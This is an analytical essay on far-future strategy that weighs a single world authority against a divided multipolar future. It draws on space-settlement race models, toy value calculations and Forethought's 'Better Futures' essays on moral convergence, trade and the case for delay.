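Sandberg found that if two technologically mature groups leave the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the richer group gets everything. It sends a probe of equal mass to every target its rival has chosen and uses its extra resources to make each probe slightly faster. On this reasoning, a group with 51 percent of the solar system could shut out a group with 49 percent. The Eudaimonians could therefore be as efficient as the Locusts and still lose every galaxy to them.

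The poorer group could still compete by launching in secret, by concentrating on a few randomly chosen targets, or by gathering resources near home before heading for a distant target. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years, while the poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly. If the poorer group first takes over nearby systems and pools their resources, it can arrive after 214 years. But this works only because the richer group made the mistake of not claiming those systems first. The poorer group has a more reliable chance if both sides can reach the speed limit, because who arrives first then depends on luck.

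The winner of a race for space might become a singleton without anyone's consent. As with any bid for permanent supremacy, rivals would have a strong reason to fight before anyone left, so an agreement to share space could help prevent a war on Earth.

There may be plenty of time to reach one. Over a billion light-years, a ship that leaves a year late can still arrive first if it travels just over a billionth faster. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might therefore wait until their technology stopped improving. But waiting favours the richer side, so the poorer side would still be tempted to slip away early.

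### Can settlers keep what they claim?

Shulman's Eudaimonians can put off enjoying their stars only if nobody takes them first. A commenter on his essay observed that if settlers couldn't defend an oasis efficiently, they would have to put everything into attack or defence. Hanson's model doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis against new arrivals.

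Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe, mainly because a defender could use scorched-earth tactics, destroying its resources to keep them from an invader. Suppose an invader uses up 10 units of resources to attack a system that contains 100. If the defender destroys 95 of them, the invader gains only 5, a net loss of 5.

This makes secure property plausible, but it doesn't show that settlers could keep their systems. Sandberg grants that the threat might not deter invaders who want something other than resources, and a power might attack just to remove a rival. Eudaimonians might also struggle to make the threat believable, because they would have to destroy the homes of people they cared about when they might have surrendered and kept a little, whereas Locusts would lose only material.

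Scorched earth also requires a fast way to destroy a star's usable energy, and Ord doubts that racers would have one. Without it, a race would probably waste little of the stars, but a conqueror would find most of a captured star intact. A fast method would let defenders deter invaders, but it would also let Dai's racers burn everything.

Any fast probe is also a potential weapon. A one-kilogram object at 87 percent of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 21 megatons of TNT. If it came from ten light-years away, the defenders would have at most about a year and a half to react after seeing the launch. It could destroy a settlement, but an attacker who wanted to move in would have to slow down and would then face whatever the defenders had hidden elsewhere in the system. Nobody has evidence from real interstellar conflicts, so estimates of which side would have the advantage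 are guesses.

Even if nobody ever attacked, a willingness to risk destruction could decide who got what. Dai illustrates this with a game that at most one of two players can win. The winner gets 3. If B wins, A still gets 2, perhaps because A would rather see a rival use the prize than see it destroyed. If A wins, B gets nothing, and if both lose, neither gets anything. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 percent chance of winning but otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

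B would press, because a 60 percent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and an even chance is worth only 1.5. A can predict this, so passing is worth 1.2 to A (a 60 percent chance of 2), pressing is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders. Nothing is wasted, and the player who cared more about avoiding destruction gets none of the prize.

Greenblatt expected the parties to be able to negotiate fairly easily, since he thought strongly locust-like values weren't very likely. If he was right, there is good reason to expect little waste, but the division could still be bad because the reckless party would have the advantage in the negotiation. A singleton with good values could remove that advantage, but only if it came to power before it had to bargain with anyone like B.

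### Rules that travel with the settlers

The expansion of space will eventually and permanently cut clusters of galaxies off from one another. Sandberg therefore argues that settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact, even though his calculations don't support the idea that settlement by itself would waste much.

Sandberg is particularly concerned about impatience. The universe is getting colder, and colder surroundings may let a civilization do far more computation with the same energy. His earlier work suggests that using resources too early could reduce the total computation by a factor of 10^30. Other researchers dispute this figure, but a much smaller one would still matter, because a race that burned 99 percent of all resources would reduce the total by only a factor of 100. If waiting brought a larger gain than that, an insecure peace, in which settlers used up their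 stars quickly for fear of being robbed, could be worse than a very wasteful race followed by secure ownership.

The powers could build the rules of a treaty into their probes. Shulman's payload argument applies to a treaty as well as to a wish to make people happy, since either would add very little to what a probe must carry. Before launch, the powers could divide up the galaxies, limit how many probes each might send to a target, and inspect one another's craft. This would require minds that reliably kept to the treaty for billions of years, just as a singleton would need colonies that kept its laws. The powers could remain separate at home, and they would need to catch cheats mainly before launch. But one hidden launch could escape the rules forever, and a singleton with complete surveillance might be better at preventing that.

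Dai also suggests a reason to prefer unity even to a peaceful division. The value of matter might increase faster than its quantity, because the waste entropy a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If value grew the same way, two separate halves of a galaxy would together be worth only half as much as the whole (½² + ½² = ½). But two owners who trusted each other could pool their halves, so this argument favours close cooperation as much as a single ruler.

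Even a singleton would be in a race if other civilizations were heading for the same galaxies. In that case, Sandberg advises concentrating on the distance at which the civilizations are likely to meet, because most of the resources still available will be there. If civilizations are rare enough, the expansion of the universe will keep them apart, and a singleton could settle space at whatever speed wasted the least.

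## How to weigh one gamble against a divided future

A singleton might bring a wonderful future everywhere or ruin everything, while several powers would probably produce a future that is only partly good. Two people who agree on every forecast about singletons can still choose differently, because they may disagree about how much a partly good future is worth.

### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which eudaemonic agents use all resources has a value of 1. A singleton turns out well with probability *p*, giving a value of 1, and otherwise gives a value of 0. In a multipolar world, conflict and racing waste a fraction *w* of all resources, and eudaemonic agents end up with a share *f* of the rest.

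If value rises in proportion to resources, the singleton is worth *p* on average and the multipolar world is worth *f*(1 − *w*). The singleton is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *f*(1 − *w*).

With *f* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.25, the threshold is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Someone who accepts this view of value should prefer a singleton with a 35 percent chance of turning out well, even though it probably won't.

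Many people would find that reckless, perhaps because they think the first galaxy full of happy people matters more than the billionth. If value grows as the square root of resources, the multipolar world is worth √0.3, or about 0.55, and the singleton is the better bet only if its chance of turning out well is above 55 percent. If value grows as the square of resources, which Wei Dai suggested it might, a 9 percent chance is enough.

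The multipolar world is a gamble too. Suppose eudaemonic agents have an even chance of ending up with 60 percent of all resources or with nothing. Their expected share is still 30 percent, so the threshold doesn't change for someone who values resources in proportion to their amount. On the square-root view, the threshold falls from 0.55 to about 0.39.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use choices like these to define how good a future is in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the research organization Forethought's "Better Futures" series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. On their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. How good a divided world is therefore depends on how high the chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would have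 to be for you to give up the divided world.

Some philosophers allow a person to be more cautious than this by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. If she counted a chance *p* of success as only *p*², she would also need a chance above 55 percent, even if she valued resources in proportion to their amount.

### Outcomes worse than nothing

A bad singleton could be worse than extinction if it filled the world with suffering. Suppose its value is −*b*. The threshold then becomes

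*p* > (0.3 + *b*)/(1 + *b*).

If a bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good (*b* = 1), the singleton needs a 65 percent chance of turning out well. If a bad singleton is ten times as bad, the required chance rises to about 94 percent.

But a divided world could contain cruel regimes too. Suppose they control a tenth of all resources and do the same harm per unit as a bad singleton. The multipolar world is then worth 0.3 − 0.1*b*, and the thresholds fall to 60 percent and about 85 percent. As *b* increases further, the threshold approaches 90 percent but never exceeds it. Someone who cares only about preventing horrors would therefore prefer division only if the chance of a cruel singleton is greater than the share of resources that cruel regimes would control in a divided world, which here is a tenth.

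### If the share keeps shrinking

Bostrom's evolutionary argument implies that *f* will fall. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 40 percent of what is left after waste, and their holdings grow one percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's.

| Years from the start | Eudaemonic share (*f*) | Threshold if value is proportional to resources | Threshold if value grows as the square root |
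|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 8% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 460 | 0.7% | 0.005 | 0.07 |

Each row gives the threshold if the share stopped falling at that point. For someone who adds up value over millions of years, the choice depends almost entirely on where the share eventually settles. If it falls towards zero, even a very small chance of a good singleton is better than division.

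This conclusion depends on two of the model's assumptions. One is that eudaemonic agents can't close the gap in growth. If they gradually spent a smaller fraction of their wealth, as patient investors could, their share would settle at about 20 percent and the thresholds would never fall below those in the second row. The other is that a bad singleton is worth nothing. If its value is instead as far below zero as a good one's is above, a singleton is worth choosing only if it has at least an even chance of turning out well, however small the eudaemonic share becomes.

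The size of *f* is also partly an ethical question, because people who forecast the same population could disagree completely about how much of it to count. Robin Hanson, who thinks poor and hardworking descendants can have good lives, would count many of competition's winners as part of the valuable share. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a forum exchange from April 2026, similarly contrasts people who want humanity to continue forever with people who would welcome a "worthy successor".

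### How narrow is the target?

The model gives a good singleton a value of 1, which may be far too high. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half of that value. In what they call a common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live free and happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this future might miss most of the possible value. Its people might treat digital minds as property, for example, or act on a mistaken theory of wellbeing. If bigger populations are better, a civilization that stayed in one solar system would miss nearly all of that value.

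They suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, so a low score on any one of them makes the whole value low. In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

The same arithmetic applies to a singleton. A humane and competent world government that scored 0.8 on each of five factors would be worth 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, barely more than the divided world's 0.3. This comparison is unfair to the singleton if the eudaemonic agents in a divided world would also make mistakes. If they made the same mistakes, both options would lose the same proportion of their value and the threshold would stay at 0.3. The divided world gains an advantage only to the extent that some groups avoid errors that a single ruler would impose on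 everyone.

The ethical view determines how demanding the target is. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because we could affect roughly 20 billion galaxies. Someone else might think there is a low ceiling on how much good humanity can add, and that one happy solar system already achieves 80 percent of it. On that view, almost any divided world with some eudaemonic agents would be close to the ceiling, and a singleton would need to be nearly certain to turn out well.

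Even this easygoing person has a problem if she counts good and bad things separately, with a similar limit on each, because one solar system full of misery would then do great damage to an otherwise perfect future. A divided civilization spread over billions of galaxies would almost certainly contain such a solar system, so she might want an authority that could reach all of it. She can avoid this problem by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then, if a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy solar system would take the future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, and conclude that most plausible views are demanding.

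The post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors in the product can't fall below zero, although we could easily produce a future that was worse than nothing. This is a serious fault in a model for comparing singletons, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix it, because two negatives multiply to a positive. The post also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. In the toy model, about 66 factors bring the average down to 10⁻²⁰. Unless we have a reason to choose a particular number of factors, the model supports the idea that a single mistake can lose much of the future's value, but not any particular estimate of the loss.

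### Would rulers come to want the right things?

A narrow target matters less if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, asks whether most people with power would learn what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If so, *p* could be high whoever ruled. Even a global dictator might work out what was valuable and bring it about. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the essay believed this.

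The essay doubts that moral reflection would lead people to agree. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. If a civilization had the technology to pursue its ultimate aims directly, a life designed for maximum bliss would look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the federal government pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk in which everyone sets out from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles even small differences in direction will have separated them widely.

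Past moral progress is limited evidence too. Oppressed groups often won better treatment by protesting and organizing. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Superintelligent advisers could correct a ruler's factual errors, but he might ask them only how to act on the values he already had. Great wealth may not make people generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

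Theories about the nature of morality offer limited help. If there are objective moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different preferences have little reason to end up with the same ones.

This seems a good case against trusting an arbitrary dictator, though nobody has observed how people would reflect with that much time and help. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be, but he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of these arguments. That range averages over futures with and without a singleton, so we can't use it as the value of a divided world.

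If values don't converge, each group may think that only its own singleton would be good, which gives it a reason to seize power. The essay answers that someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime, which would improve a future without convergence by about one part in a million. If values do converge, the future is likely to be much better, and ordinary work on survival or better institutions could improve it by more than that. This argument is persuasive for an individual but much weaker for a government or an AI company that already has a real chance of supremacy, since winning might give it most of the future instead of a millionth.

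### Trading across moral differences

Groups that never agree on values can still bargain, and Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that each may do better on average by compromising than by fighting for everything. If winning everything is worth 1 and each side values resources in proportion to the amount it gets, two equally matched sides would get 0.5 each on average from a fight, even if fighting used up no resources. Both would do better with any shared arrangement that each considered worth more than 0.5.

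Such arrangements are easiest when the groups want different things. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while another wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't care where it is. The first can take our galaxy and the second all the others. Both get nearly everything they want, so in the model the divided world is worth almost 1 to each, and hardly any singleton would be worth the risk.

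One use of resources can sometimes serve two views. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create beings that are both blissful and wise. But Forethought thinks large gains are unlikely when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

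A fitness-maximizer also wants as much as possible, but it might not care whether its workers enjoy themselves. Suppose that in the original example the competitors hold the 45 percent of resources that are neither wasted nor held by eudaemonic agents, and that giving their workers good lives would reduce their output by 1 percent. Eudaemonic agents could compensate the competitors for this loss with about half a percent of all resources. If these workers' lives counted half as much as eudaemonic lives per unit of resources, the value of the divided world would rise from 0.3 to about 0.52.

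The payments would have to continue forever, and somebody would have to check that the competitors kept the bargain. If the eudaemonic agents' share kept falling, the payments would take all their income by the time it reached about 1 percent. Trade could therefore save much of what competition threatens, but only if it started early and the eudaemonic agents kept a substantial share.

Bargaining also lets groups extort resources by threatening to cause suffering that only their rivals care about. On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out such threats with even a small fraction of the world's resources could destroy most of the future's value. A singleton could forbid these threats. A legal system shared by several powers could too, but Forethought isn't sure that all the parties would accept one or that it would last.

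Forethought's February 2026 follow-up essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal*, adds that too much division can prevent good outcomes that almost everyone wants. The cause is the free-rider problem that Bostrom saw in markets, where each person would rather spend on himself and let others pay for a shared ideal.

The essay therefore recommends spreading power widely, but not among millions of independent communities that can't make anyone contribute. A government that could tax people for goals they had voted for would meet both conditions, although better voluntary methods might also work. The earlier essay warns that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view. These arguments count heavily against a dictatorship but much less against a democratic singleton. A democratic singleton would still need to protect minorities, because a majority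 could ban something it doesn't care about but others value above everything else.

### Not knowing which view is right

Few people are certain whether value is proportional to resources. Those who are unsure might average each option's value across several views, but the result depends on how they put those views on a common scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option gives a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, with a 5 percent chance each of the best future and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. The choice resembles the one between a stable divided world and a singleton. If every view gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future a value of 1, and dystopia means the worst feasible future, their illustrative numbers imply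 these scores:

| Option | Value has no limits | Value is limited in both directions | Only good has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious | 0.6 | 0.6 | about −999 |

The last column values the worst future at −10,000. That value determines the average regardless of the other two views, and it makes the ambitious option look far worse than extinction.

Combining the views that way would, oddly, make the view without limits lose nearly all its influence just because the universe turned out to be bigger. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we might affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On the view without limits, the best possible future would then have become vastly better. If that future's value had to stay at 1, the value of every smaller benefit would have shrunk to almost nothing.

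Another method rescales each view so that the options vary equally in value on all of them, and slightly favours the safe option. A third compares the views in pairs, looking for outcomes that seem to have the same value on both, and strongly favours the ambitious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw only modest conclusions. One is that the view without limits should probably count for more when every option is better than extinction, which would favour a singleton that was unlikely to do terrible harm. But people who agree on the forecasts, and even on how likely each ethical view is to be right, can still prefer different options.

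### Keeping several powers until more is known

So much uncertainty seems a good reason to wait. Several powers can merge later, but a singleton might never allow itself to be divided. Delay also gives people time to learn. Assadi points out that if humanity wants to choose its future, it needs to know much more about the consequences of its choices and to coordinate better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proposed singleton has a 50 percent chance of turning out well. A century of study would raise that to 90 percent or lower it to 10 percent, with equal probability. If the chance rises, people create the singleton. Otherwise they keep a divided world worth 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for creating the singleton now.

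MacAskill's idea of *viatopia* has a similar purpose. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes it as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, without deciding in advance what that future is. Forethought published an essay by MacAskill on the idea in January 2026. The aim is attractive, but it doesn't settle how many powers there should be, because a society could try to preserve its options with one or with several. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the "Better Futures" approach is doubt about how much anyone can do to improve the long-run future.

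Waiting also works only if people can recognize mistakes and correct them. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) asks whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy, including the claim that democracies correct policy errors, will still hold in the far future. Advanced AI, space settlement and economic change could undermine the conditions those arguments assume. If they did, people might learn nothing useful from a century of divided rule.

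Delay is also consistent with Bostrom's view, since he separates whether we will eventually need a singleton from whether to promote one now. The model helps show why the answers can differ. A singleton that people founded after they had learned to build trustworthy institutions might have a 90 percent chance of turning out well, while one that a government imposed in a hurry might have a 10 percent chance. The 90 percent chance exceeds every threshold in the table of shrinking shares, but the 10 percent chance exceeds only some of the thresholds for shares of 8 percent or less.

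The strongest reply is that competition would continue during the century of study. A one-point gap in growth would halve the eudaemonic share over that time, lowering the value of waiting from 0.6 to about 0.53. Eudaemonic agents might also become too weak to found the singleton they had been studying, or somebody else might found one first. If either outcome left them with only their reduced share, a 7 percent chance of it would be enough to make waiting worse than acting at once. Among digital minds whose wealth grew a hundred times faster, the century's losses would occur in one year.

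Assadi describes a subtler danger. Competition can change what people value, so even if they later stop it and choose their future, their choice will reflect values that competition has shaped. A population selected for hard work over centuries might study the matter carefully and see nothing worth protecting in music or leisure.

This reply is most convincing when competition is fast and its losses are permanent. It is less convincing as a reason to create a singleton now, because the powers could instead agree to slow the most irreversible steps, such as copying minds and launching probes, while they deliberated. If they couldn't keep even a temporary agreement, they would have to choose between a singleton they didn't yet understand and a divided world whose value was falling.
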